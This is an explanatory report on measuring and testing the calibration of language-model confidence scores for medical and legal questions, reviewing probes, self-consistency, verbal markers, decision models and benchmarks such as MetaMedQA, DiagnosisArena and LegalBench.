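None of the test sets was medical or legal. The closest is GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology, but knowing biology is very different from deciding what to do for a patient.

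### Probes and repeated sampling

A probe computes a confidence score from a model's activations without changing the model. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that predict, before a model starts to answer a question, whether its answer will be right. They run the question through the model once and average the last token's activations across all layers, which gives a few thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

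Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as its training target. A score of 0.7 therefore means that about seven attempts in ten would succeed. This is useful for deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model, but less useful to a lawyer looking at one particular answer, because correct and incorrect answers to the same question get the same score.

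For each of three models, Yang and colleagues fitted a probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on all seven. The table shows some of the results for one model, Olmo-3-7B. GSM8K and MATH-500 are both mathematics sets, and MATH-500 is the harder one. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. The numbers are Brier scores that compare the probe's output with the share of attempts that were right, so a perfect probe would score 0. They are not comparable with Brier scores for single answers.

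| Probe fitted on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Random scores | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.257 |

The probe fitted on GSM8K works nearly as well on MATH-500 as the one fitted on MATH-500 itself, which scores 0.037. On SimpleQA, the GSM8K probe does about twice as badly as random scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes carry over reasonably well within a domain but not consistently between domains.

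Differences in base accuracy probably explain much of the failure. Olmo gets 93% of GSM8K questions right but only 2% of SimpleQA questions, so a probe fitted on one set gives confidence scores at the wrong level for the other. The effect is even clearer in another of the models, gpt-oss-20b, whose SimpleQA probe had a Brier score of 0.85 on GSM8K, about the same as if it had given every question a confidence of 0.05. Such a probe might still rank the questions usefully, in which case recalibration could correct its scores. Yang and colleagues report transfer between sets only as Brier scores, which do not separate errors in the overall level of confidence from errors in ranking.

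MMLU is the most relevant target because its subjects include professional medicine and professional law, although Yang and colleagues give results only for the whole collection. The probes fitted on trivia had little or no advantage there over a constant equal to the model's average accuracy on MMLU, although setting that constant requires some marked questions from the target domain. For one model, the trivia probe scored 0.121, compared with roughly 0.13 for the constant and 0.100 for the probe fitted on MMLU. For the other two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the trivia probes scored 0.126 and 0.107, compared with roughly 0.12 and 0.10 for the constant. The constant's scores are estimates based on the score of the random baseline.

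Fitting a probe on a mixture of domains gave uneven results. For Olmo and Qwen, a probe fitted on both TriviaQA and GSM8K did worse on MMLU than a probe fitted on either one alone. For gpt-oss, the combined probe did better than both of those, and even better than a probe fitted on MMLU itself.

A hospital could instead fit a probe on its own questions if it had enough of them. Yang and colleagues had only 348 training questions for GPQA. The probe for Qwen failed even on other GPQA questions, where its ranking had a correlation of about −0.01 with the true one. The probe for Olmo reached 0.40 with the same number of training questions, so a few hundred may or may not be enough. Sampling enough answers is less of an obstacle, because probes fitted with 10 answers per question did about as well as those fitted with 100.

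Self-consistency involves no fitting, so it avoids the problem of a wrong source domain. With ten sampled answers per question, its Brier scores on MMLU were 0.110 for Olmo, 0.092 for Qwen and 0.067 for gpt-oss. It scored better than the trivia probes for all three models, and better than the MMLU probes for Qwen and gpt-oss.

On the harder GPQA questions, self-consistency did worse than the trivia probe for Olmo (0.225 against 0.123) and Qwen (0.166 against 0.137), but better for gpt-oss. Taking more samples helps only up to a point, because the method still gives high confidence to wrong answers that the model repeats. It also takes far more computation than a probe, which adds less work than generating one more token.

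### Words such as "probably"

Many products express confidence in words instead of numbers. A word or phrase can serve as a confidence score if someone measures how often answers containing it are right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven models and seven question sets. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes/no questions, and 20 of those answers were right, so the phrase gets a score of 0.65.

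Liu and colleagues built such a lookup table from each set's training questions, then applied it to new questions from the same set and to questions from the other six sets. Two of the sets were MedMCQA, which contains medical exam questions, and CaseHOLD, in which the task is to identify the holding (the legal ruling) of a cited case.

The lookup tables had an average ECE of 0.082 on new questions from the set used to build them and 0.177 on other sets. Asking the models directly for a number gave 0.166, so using a table built on a different set was slightly worse on average than using no table. The comparison between same-set tables and plain numbers is not entirely fair, because the tables drew on thousands of marked answers and nobody had recalibrated the numbers.

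The ECE was 0.063 for medicine and 0.095 for law. Each figure comes from a table built on the same set it was tested on, using 9,686 medical questions and 8,396 legal ones. The figures show what a large local lookup table can achieve, but they do not measure whether a table built on trivia would work in a clinic. The cross-set average of 0.177 includes medicine and law, but Liu and colleagues do not report separate cross-set results for them.

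How often a model is right when it uses a given confidence word depends heavily on how hard the questions are. On average, the correlation between a word's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on a question set was 0.76. An answer marked "probably" therefore tended to be correct more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

Even the order of the words varied between sets. The average rank correlation was only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. Answers marked "quite sure" might be right more often than those marked "likely" in one set and less often in another. A new local table can fix this too, because it gives each word its own value regardless of the old order.

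Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using any word that marks answers with an accuracy below 10%. This seems too harsh, because three of the seven sets consisted of yes/no questions. A blind guess on those is right half the time, so a word with an accuracy below 10% would have to mark answers that are much worse than guesses.

Larger and more accurate models were steadier. GPT-4o's ECE on other sets was 0.118, compared with 0.248 for Mistral-7B. All seven models are now fairly old. Newer ones may use these words more consistently, but it would be unwise to assume so without a local test.

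### Decision models

A decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options and writes no text. Snowflake, a data company, offers one that accepts three types of question: a choice from a list, a score on an ordered scale, and a yes/no question. In the company's example, the questions about a customer's message are which department should handle it, how frustrated the customer is, and whether the matter is urgent.

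For the department, the sample reply in Snowflake's announcement gives billing a probability of 0.954, technical support 0.029 and sales 0.017. It also gives a separate value called "confidence", which is 0.931. Snowflake's two sample values both fit the formula

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{K p_{\max} - 1}{K - 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. This is a reasonable measure of how far the model is from guessing, but it is not the probability that the answer is right. If the formula holds generally, a cut-off of 0.9 on this value requires a probability of 0.95 with two options, 0.933 with three and 0.91 with ten.

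Other products define confidence differently. *Evaluating decision models for document categorization*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a trial of Laya, a free decision model, in which the reported confidence is the highest probability. A tester should therefore find out which number the product will compare with the review threshold, and test that number.

The Thoughtworks trial sorted generated documents into law, medicine, finance and technology. One legal document received a probability of 0.826 for law. Cooking recipes and a poem scored below a preset threshold, so the software marked them as uncategorised. This is encouraging because the probabilities must add up to 1 even when no category fits. But recipes are very different from contracts, and a document that nearly fits a category would be a harder test. Recognising that a document is about medicine is also much easier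 than answering a medical question.

Snowflake reports that its model had the highest quality score of 72 models on 29 benchmarks, but this is the vendor's own result, and the score does not measure calibration. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* is more useful to a tester because it calls a cut-off such as 0.8 arbitrary unless someone has measured its effect on the specific task. The company used 300 consumer complaints about financial products to examine the scores, another 300 to choose a cut-off, and 3,000 more to test that cut-off unchanged. It compared the model's answers with categories recorded in a public archive, but nobody had independently checked those categories. A clinic or law firm could copy this design, preferably with reference answers checked by its own experts.

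### Is there one confidence skill?

If a model had one general ability to judge its own answers, training it on questions that are inexpensive to collect might be enough to make its confidence reliable in medicine and law, but a developer would have to train and test each ability if the model had several.

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that confidence involves separate abilities for different kinds of task. It divides tasks into two families, reasoning tasks and tasks in which the model has to find or copy information. Confidence training carried over within each family, but training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse. The paper proposes splitting confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on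 example answers) with this split was enough to restore transfer between the families.

Some work in medicine and law is mostly reasoning, such as working out a diagnosis from symptoms, and some is mostly retrieval, such as finding a dose in a guideline or a notice period in a lease. If the paper is right, a good result on exam questions may be weak evidence of how a tool that searches documents will perform, even within the same field.

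In CALIBER, training on mathematics improved confidence on trivia. This seems to conflict with the other paper's result, but the two may be compatible. The trivia questions require the model to remember a fact, not locate one in a document. None of CALIBER's test sets required finding or copying information from a supplied text, so CALIBER did not test the other paper's main claim.

The probe results are weaker evidence for separate abilities than they appear, because a probe can fail on a new domain just because its scores are calibrated to a different base accuracy.

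*BAS* (2026), which evaluates confidence by the decisions it would lead to, also reports that reliability depends strongly on the task. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, frontier and other large models had an ECE near zero without special training, but even frontier models were severely overconfident on some harder tasks. The MedQA result does not settle the dispute, because a model that is always highly confident will look well calibrated wherever it is nearly always right.

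On this evidence, the abilities seem to be separate but partly overlapping. Some ability to rank answers carried over from mathematics, but the level of confidence did not adjust enough when the questions became much harder. In the larger CALIBER model, AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.86 on every set, while ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.40.

A clinic or firm that can reach a model only through a provider's interface must normally choose among confidence stated as a number, confidence stated in words, and repeated sampling. With a few hundred marked cases, repeated sampling is probably a safer start than a probe, if the extra cost is acceptable. A probe becomes more attractive with thousands of marked questions and access to the model's internals. Reinforcement learning makes most sense for a company already training its own model.

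| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule | Model weights and hardware for training | A few extra tokens | Large gains from mathematics to science and trivia, but still far too confident on SimpleQA; CALIBER did not test medicine or law |
| Probe | Model activations | Less than one extra token | Good between mathematics sets, often poor between mathematics and factual questions; medicine and law only as part of MMLU |
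| Self-consistency | Any chatbot | About ten full answers | No fitting needed; better than trivia probes on MMLU for all three models, but on GPQA for only one |
| Words with a lookup table | Any chatbot | A few extra tokens | Average ECE doubles on other sets; medicine and law included but not reported separately |
| Decision model | A vendor's service, or a downloadable model | One short call; about 0.9 seconds per document in the Thoughtworks trial | Snowflake and Thoughtworks tested sorting by category, not calibration on medical or legal questions |

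## Building a medical test

After choosing how to obtain confidence scores, a tester needs medical questions to ask the model. Most studies use examination questions because they are plentiful and come with an answer key. MedQA collects questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, and MedMCQA collects them from medical entrance examinations in India. But the questions that arise in a hospital differ from these in subject and difficulty, and many are not multiple choice, so a result from an examination set may not apply there.

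### Splitting the results by specialty and question type

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. Six are common specialties such as cardiology and paediatrics, with 145 questions each. The other five are biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology. A language model sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition.

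Semantic entropy did best overall of the four confidence methods Testoni and Calixto compared on all ten models, but it needs ten answers per question. It worked well even for the smallest model. Methods based on token probability mostly did badly on both calibration and discrimination, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked better with larger models. However, Testoni and Calixto used an easy version of semantic entropy, which groups the answers by the option chosen. Software that judges whether two free-text diagnoses mean the same thing will make mistakes, so the method may do worse without multiple-choice options.

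They also tried a less compute-intensive method on two models that write out their reasoning. It counts the tokens, the questions and the uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, and a regression predicts from these counts whether the answer is right. The table lists AUROC, then ECE, for the common specialties.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 / 0.168 | 0.74 / 0.159 |
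| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69 / 0.097 | 0.77 / 0.128 |
| Counts from the reasoning | 0.79 / 0.014 | 0.77 / 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 / 0.051 | 0.86 / 0.065 |

Comparing the counting method's low ECE with that of the other methods is not quite fair, because Testoni and Calixto fitted the counting method on 40% of the questions and did not recalibrate the others. The counting method also needs refitting for each model. More uses of "Wait" went with a lower predicted chance of being right in DeepSeek's reasoning but a higher one in s1.1's.

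The most accurate model was often not the best calibrated. In paediatrics, Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated than DeepSeek, although it got about 85% of questions right and DeepSeek got about 89%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC overall but some of the worst calibration. Perhaps a weak model's guesses vary from one attempt to the next, which makes its errors easy to spot, while a strong model repeats the few errors it makes. If so, a hospital that picks a model by accuracy alone could have fewer errors but more trouble catching them.

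Testoni and Calixto also built prediction sets, which are short lists of options meant to include the right answer at a chosen rate. They aimed for 90% and tested three models on the common specialties. The lists contained the right answer 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek, 90.1% for the medically tuned OpenBioLLM-70B, and only 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama missed the target in all six specialties. OpenBioLLM met it overall but reached only 86.2% on the 145 infectious disease questions. A shortfall of that size could easily be chance, but a model that reaches 90% overall can still fall short in one specialty.

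Sampling settings can also matter, including temperature, which controls how random the output is. DeepSeek's ECE was about 0.05 at the original temperature of 0.6 but 0.119 at a temperature of 1. Testers should use the same settings as the product.

### When every model fails

All ten models scored only 27% to 35% on the 130 questions about speech-language pathology, the treatment of speech, language and swallowing problems. Guessing would give 25%. Testoni and Calixto note that the creators of the question set had also found that models did badly on these questions. The models may know very little about this specialty, or the answer key may be wrong.

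An error in the answer key seems more likely. DeepSeek got 93% right in clinical psychology and 86% in occupational therapy, so it would be strange for it to know little about a neighbouring profession. The best model beat the worst by at least 15 percentage points in every other specialty, but by only 7 points here, a difference that chance could produce with 130 questions. The two reasoning models ranked in the middle. Strong models normally still outscore weak ones on hard questions, whereas a scrambled key would lower all their scores to about the same level. Missing material, such as a recording that a question refers to, could have a similar effect.

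A tester can check the answer key with little effort. If the strongest models mostly give the same answer and the key marks it wrong, the key is suspect. A speech-language pathologist could also answer thirty of the questions without seeing the key. If the specialist disagrees with the key on most of them, the tester should drop the questions.

Errors in the answer key make well-calibrated confidence scores look badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 87% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.87. If the key marks only 31% of its answers as right, its measured expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.56 instead of 0. If the key is wrong in this way for only 130 of 1,810 questions and correct for the rest, the overall ECE still rises to 0.04.

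The speech-language questions may also have distorted the results by question type. Testoni and Calixto found that questions about procedures were especially hard. DeepSeek, for example, got 63% of them right, compared with 84% of diagnosis questions. But its accuracy averaged 87% over the ten specialties other than speech-language, which is higher than its accuracy on any of the six question types, so the results by type must include the speech-language questions. If many of those are about procedures, a faulty answer key could explain why procedures look hard.

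### Questions with no right answer on the list

Unlike exam questions, real cases are not guaranteed to have a right answer, so a medical test should also include some questions that have no correct option or cannot be answered.

Griot and colleagues (2025) built MetaMedQA for this purpose and stated their conclusion in the title of their *Nature Communications* paper, *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Metacognition here means judging one's own knowledge. The test adds two options to the usual four: "None of the above", which is the right answer to 115 of the 1,373 questions, and "I don't know or cannot answer", which is the right answer to 162. Some of these 277 questions are ordinary ones with the right option removed, some are malformed, and 100 are about an organ that does not exist.

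*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) ran the set on two recent models: Jev, a decision model that the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI that was asked to state a probability for each option. Of the 162 questions whose right answer was "I don't know or cannot answer", Jev chose that option for 17 and GPT-6 Sol for 14. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions to be answered from abstracts, both models also chose "maybe" for only about a quarter of the questions where it was right.

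The 162 questions account for much of GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence. Of its 237 errors on the whole set, 148 were on these questions. Its accuracy was 83% overall but 93% on the other questions. Its average confidence was 0.97, so leaving the 162 questions out would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 15 percentage points to between 4 and 7.

The result therefore depends heavily on the share of such questions in the test. They make up 12% of MetaMedQA. If they made up 2% of a clinic's questions and GPT-6 Sol's average confidence stayed at 0.97, the gap would be about 6 points. At 30%, it would be almost 30 points. Testers should report results for the two kinds of question separately, then combine them in the proportion they expect in practice.

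### Warnings and missing information

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA and changed them in two ways. They asked five models for an answer and a stated confidence each time.

In the first setting, the researchers left the question intact and added a warning. The strongest version said the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. The warnings had little effect on the models.

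| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Confidence, no warning | Accuracy, strongest warning | Confidence, strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Even with the warning, the questions were complete and accuracy barely changed, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same, as GPT-5 did. The other four models were already overconfident without the warning. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the steady confidence as a failure to take in uncertainty, but these results do not support that conclusion. A better test would delete a fact that the answer depends on, such as a laboratory result, and have a clinician confirm that the question can no longer be answered.

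The second setting replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose it for 38% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 37%, Mistral for 24%, GPT-5 for 19% and LLaMA for 16%. (LLaMA's figures need some caution, since its rates of abstention and of wrong answers in the paper do not add up to 100%.) Again, the questions were complete and only the right answer was missing, so a model that took the new option literally had a reason to reject it as false.

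Tests should count confident errors as well as abstentions, because a low confidence score can be as useful as a refusal. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on abstentions, but it made fewer confident errors. It gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Its average confidence was also lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.86. A clinic that sends low-confidence answers to a doctor would therefore catch more of GPT-5's errors.

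LLaMA's confidence here depended heavily on how it was measured. Its average stated confidence was 0.97, but the average token probability of the option it chose was 0.28. With four options, an even split would be 0.25, so the token probabilities suggest that LLaMA barely favored its choice over the others. The paper does not give token probabilities for the original questions, so it is unclear whether removing the right answer lowered them or they were already this low.

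### "None of the above" and the option to abstain

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option with "none of the above", which made that the correct answer. The study tested 23 models without written reasoning, including two versions of Jev and several similar decision models. This part of the study used 2,382 questions about clinical judgments such as diagnosis.

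Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The newer version of Jev went from 78% to 66%, and D3-27B, an open decision model with the best overall accuracy in the study, went from 82% to 67%. The models could not answer some of the questions even in their original form. But on questions that Jev had originally answered correctly, it recognised that the right diagnosis was missing only about 70% of the time, and chose a wrong one in the rest.

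The three studies give very different impressions of how often models notice a problem.

| Test | Option the model should have chosen | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA, as run by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho | "I don't know or cannot answer" | 9% (GPT-6 Sol), 10% (Jev) |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" | 16% to 38% |
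| Du and colleagues | "None of the above" | 66% (Jev), 67% (D3-27B) |

The questions and most of the models differ between rows, but Jev appears in both the first and last. It is apparently much better at rejecting four diagnoses than at marking a question as nonsensical or unanswerable. A product that offers only one of these options should be tested with that option and its exact wording.

Du and colleagues also kept all the original options and added one called ABSTAIN, to see whether models would choose it on questions they were likely to get wrong. The option helped very little. Jev abstained on about 4.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than its original accuracy on the full set. Part of that gain came from dropping harder questions, since Jev had done slightly better on the same remaining questions before the option was added. Kev-4B, another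 decision model, abstained on 24% of questions and gained 4 points, but it also did worse than before on the questions it still answered.

This comparison on the same questions is worth copying because, without it, a tester might conclude that the ABSTAIN option improved the model's answers when it had only removed some hard questions. The results also suggest that a review threshold should not rely on the model to report uncertainty unprompted.

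### Asking the same question in another form

When Du and colleagues reordered the answer options, Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, changed its answer to 10% of the questions. Overall accuracy would not show these changes, since it moved by only 0.2 points because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Testers should therefore shuffle the options, and an answer that changes with their order probably deserves a low confidence score.

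The form also affects the probabilities. Du and colleagues compared the usual way of scoring Jev, in which the options' probabilities add up to 1, with a series of yes/no questions. In the second method, the model gives a separate probability that each option is the correct diagnosis. If it gives appendicitis 0.84 and each of the other three options 0.02, dividing by the sum gives appendicitis a score of 0.84/0.90, or about 0.93.

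One test pooled 8,742 questions from 15 datasets and accepted every answer with a confidence score of at least 0.9. With the usual scoring, 40% to 42% of Jev's answers passed, depending on the version, and about 80% of those were right. When the scores came from yes/no questions instead, 19% to 25% passed, and 90% to 97% of those were right. A clinic that trusted the usual scores would expect at most one in ten accepted answers to be wrong, but about two in ten would be.

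Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer answers. When Du and colleagues accepted the top 25% of answers under each method, accuracy was 90% to 92% with the yes/no questions and 90% with the usual scoring. The yes/no method had a clearer advantage in the top 5%, with over 99% right compared with 94% to 95%. For D3-27B, however, the yes/no method lowered accuracy in the top 20% from 98% to 92%. No form is best for all models, so the choice of form has to be part of the test.

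Dividing each option's probability by the sum can hide that every option scored low, as it can with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. A tester who uses yes/no questions should therefore keep the original probabilities and check whether low ones predict that the right option is absent.

### Whether medical tuning helps

Developers often train a general model further on medical text. So far, there is little evidence that this makes the model's confidence in its medical answers more reliable.

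Testoni and Calixto report that medically tuned models were often overconfident and suggest that the tuning is a likely cause. In their run at a temperature of 1, OpenBioLLM-70B had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.040 and 0.036 for two general Llama models of the same size. But the other medically tuned model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, had the lowest ECE of all ten models, 0.030, so medical tuning does not always lead to overconfidence.

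*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) makes a closer comparison between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on medical text. One task was to choose the right definition of a medical term in a patient's notes. The general model got 76% right and UltraMedical 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other task was to decide whether a term in the notes was specialist jargon. The general model got 59% right and UltraMedical 53%, where guessing would get 50%.

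UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks, especially among its most confident answers. It tended to treat any word in a medical note as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". On the jargon task, it was wrong on 368 terms that the general model got right, and 367 of these were ordinary words that it called jargon. Its average margin in favour of these wrong answers is equivalent to a probability of about 0.95. The general model was wrong on 197 terms that UltraMedical got right, with a margin equivalent to about 0.84.

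Recognising jargon is very different from treating patients, and the study compared only one pair of models. Keng and Sun also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of medical tuning in general from the effect of the particular data and procedure used for UltraMedical. They tried to train their own version for a controlled comparison, but it was not good enough to use. Their result is a reason to test a medical model alongside the general model it came from, but it is not evidence that hospitals should avoid medical models.

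### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models can write out more reasoning before they answer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, argue that this makes overconfidence worse. In one test, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified each of 1,053 substances and other exposures. The agency classifies them by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

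The model was right 66.9% of the time without reasoning. Accuracy fell to 62.4% once it was allowed some reasoning and was 62.2% at the maximum reasoning length. The model also overstated the evidence more when it reasoned. Its average classification was 15.6% too high without reasoning and 35.6% too high with a budget of 320 tokens.

The test measures whether the model can identify how sure experts are that something causes cancer. A review threshold depends instead on the model's confidence in its own answer. For example, a model could wrongly call a substance "probably carcinogenic" but sensibly give that answer a confidence of only 0.3. Lacombe and colleagues did not measure this second kind of confidence.

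Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol with and without reasoning. On MetaMedQA, reasoning raised accuracy by 2 points and left the ECE almost the same (0.146 with reasoning and 0.145 without). On DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases, it raised accuracy by 3 points, lowered the ECE from 0.097 to 0.084 and raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77. On PubMedQA, however, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.73. These results come from single runs in a preliminary paper, but they don't support a general rule that reasoning harms calibration. Reasoning seems to help a little when a case needs working out, but not when the answer depends mostly on knowledge.

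Lacombe and colleagues also let models search the web in a similar test on climate science, and accuracy rose from 49% to 89%. The test's statements came from public reports that print the experts' confidence next to each one, so the models may have found the answers. The same can happen with a medical test whose questions are online, so a product that can search needs to be tested on questions that have never been published.

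### From examination questions to patients

A score can mean something different on diagnostic cases than on examination questions. For the study by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, the table shows how many answers Jev and GPT-6 Sol (with reasoning) scored at 0.9 or higher, and how many of those were right.

| Questions | Jev: scored at least 0.9 | Jev: right among these | GPT-6 Sol: scored at least 0.9 | GPT-6 Sol: right among these |
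|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (examination) | 53% | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 77% | 88% | 74% | 86% |
| DiagnosisArena (published cases) | 17% | 76% | 71% | 91% |

Jev's high confidence scores were more reliable than GPT-6 Sol's on examination questions but less reliable on diagnostic cases. A hospital that chose between them using MetaMedQA's calibration figures might have picked the wrong one for diagnosis. The comparison is imperfect because MetaMedQA includes the unanswerable questions that GPT-6 Sol handled badly. DiagnosisArena also excludes cases that language models solved easily, so its cases are harder than those in an ordinary clinic.

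Jev's AUROC fell from 0.85 on MetaMedQA to 0.65 on DiagnosisArena. This is a more serious problem than scores that are too high, because rescaling can correct high scores but not a poor ranking.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) also found that calibration differed between examination questions and 52 written diagnostic cases within a single specialty. GPT-6 Sol's answers were all correct in both sets when it stated a probability of at least 0.9, but it did so for almost all of the examination questions and only 44% of the cases. If a department checked every answer below 0.9 and planned its staffing on the examination result, it would expect to check hardly any answers but would have to check more than half on cases like these. Only about 23 cases reached 0.9, so even with no errors among them, the real error rate could be as high as 12%.

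All of these cases were written for readers, with the relevant findings already selected. *MedJev* (2026) also tests a decision model on what happened to hospital patients. The model's ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of medical questions, and between 0.147 and 0.286 on four patient outcomes.

The worst result was for deaths in hospital. The model gave patients an average 31.2% probability of dying, but 2.6% died. It had no training on these outcomes, so it probably had no information about how rare death was among these patients. Recalibrating the scores on cases with known outcomes reduced the ECE for deaths from 0.286 to 0.007 without changing the AUROC. The scores were too high overall, which local data could correct, unlike Jev's poor ranking on DiagnosisArena.

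The probability that a patient will die is a prediction about the patient, whereas a confidence score is the probability that the model's answer is correct. If a model answers "will survive" with a confidence of 0.69 and 97% of those patients survive, it is underconfident in its answers but overestimates the risk of death, at 31% instead of 3%. A test report should state whether its probabilities refer to the outcome or to the model's answer.

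Data from real patients can be easy or hard for a model. In the study by Du and colleagues, Jev got over 94% right on MIMIC-CDM, a set of diagnoses drawn from hospital records. But it got only 21% to 28% right on CTG-21, where the task is to classify fetal heart-rate recordings from numerical features. Always choosing the most common class would have given 54%. At the 0.9 cut-off with yes/no scoring, CTG-21 supplied none of the accepted answers, while MIMIC-CDM and one other dataset supplied 70% to 78% of them. The accuracy of accepted answers over all 15 datasets therefore mostly reflects those two.

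Good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration in diagnosis, and even weaker evidence for predictions about individual patients. Testing on exam questions may still help rule out a method, since a confidence score that is unreliable on clear questions is unlikely to do better on unclear ones. There seems to be no evidence about models' confidence in real consultations, where patients leave things out and the model has to decide what to ask before it can answer.

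A hospital could start by running the model on incoming questions and recording its answers and confidence scores without showing them to anyone. Clinicians would later mark the answers without seeing the scores. Establishing the correct answers is hard because some diagnoses become clear only after weeks, and patients who recover at home may never get one. If the hospital marks only the cases with a confirmed diagnosis, it will mostly be testing the model on patients who were ill enough to need more tests.

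## Building a legal test

The first step in building a legal test is to decide what counts as a right answer, because a confidence of 0.8 has no clear meaning without one. A hospital can often check a model's answer against a later confirmed diagnosis, but many legal questions are never settled, because no court rules on them and good lawyers disagree.

### What counts as a right answer in law

The easiest questions to mark are about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a cited case exists, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. Public records show whether each answer is right, so the probability of being right is well defined.

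Classification questions ask which of a few labels fits a document. ContractNLI is a set of contracts paired with statements such as "the recipient may keep copies of confidential information". The contract either supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Human annotators chose the labels in the answer key, so a confidence score here is the probability of matching an annotator. This probability is also well defined, provided that a second careful reader would usually choose the same label. To check this, a tester can have two lawyers separately label the same fifty contracts. If they agree on only 85% of the labels, an average confidence of 0.97 is probably too high even for an excellent model.

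Contested questions are harder to test because there is no record of the right answer. If a client asks whether three months is "reasonable notice" for ending a distribution agreement, the probability of being right is undefined until the tester turns the question into one with an observable answer. The tester could, for example, ask what a particular court will decide, or what share of qualified lawyers would accept the model's answer. The two can differ, since a court may reject a reading that nine lawyers in ten favour.

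Measuring the share of lawyers who accept an answer takes a larger panel than most testers can afford. If seven lawyers out of ten accept it, the share among all lawyers could be from about 40% to 89%. A panel of ten can therefore show that a question is contested, but not whether 0.6 or 0.8 is the better score. If neither approach suits the product, having the model set out the arguments for each reading without a number may be better.

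A case's holding is the legal ruling that decided it. Lawyers can argue for years about how broad a holding is, but a later court's written summary of it is a matter of record, so a test can use that summary as its answer key. The key should also record the date and jurisdiction for which it is correct.

### LegalBench and its six kinds of reasoning

Most legal tests borrow from LegalBench (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of tasks covering six kinds of reasoning. The first four follow a common American account of how lawyers work: they find the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion.

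Some examples in the table concern hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its content is true.

| Kind of reasoning | Example | What a tester has to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide which legal rule a set of facts is about | One label |
| Rule-recall | State the hearsay rule in US federal courts | Usually free text |
| Rule-application | Explain how the hearsay rule applies to a statement | A free-text explanation |
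| Rule-conclusion | Decide whether the statement is hearsay | Yes or no |
| Interpretation | Decide whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause | Usually one label |
| Rhetorical-understanding | Decide whether a passage from a judgment serves a certain purpose in the argument | One label |

Confidence is easy to test when the answer is a single label. Explanations are harder because four steps may be right and the fifth wrong. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) mentions marking by type of error, such as misstating the rule. A tester could count an explanation as right only if it has no such errors, but should then tell the model to give its confidence in the whole explanation.

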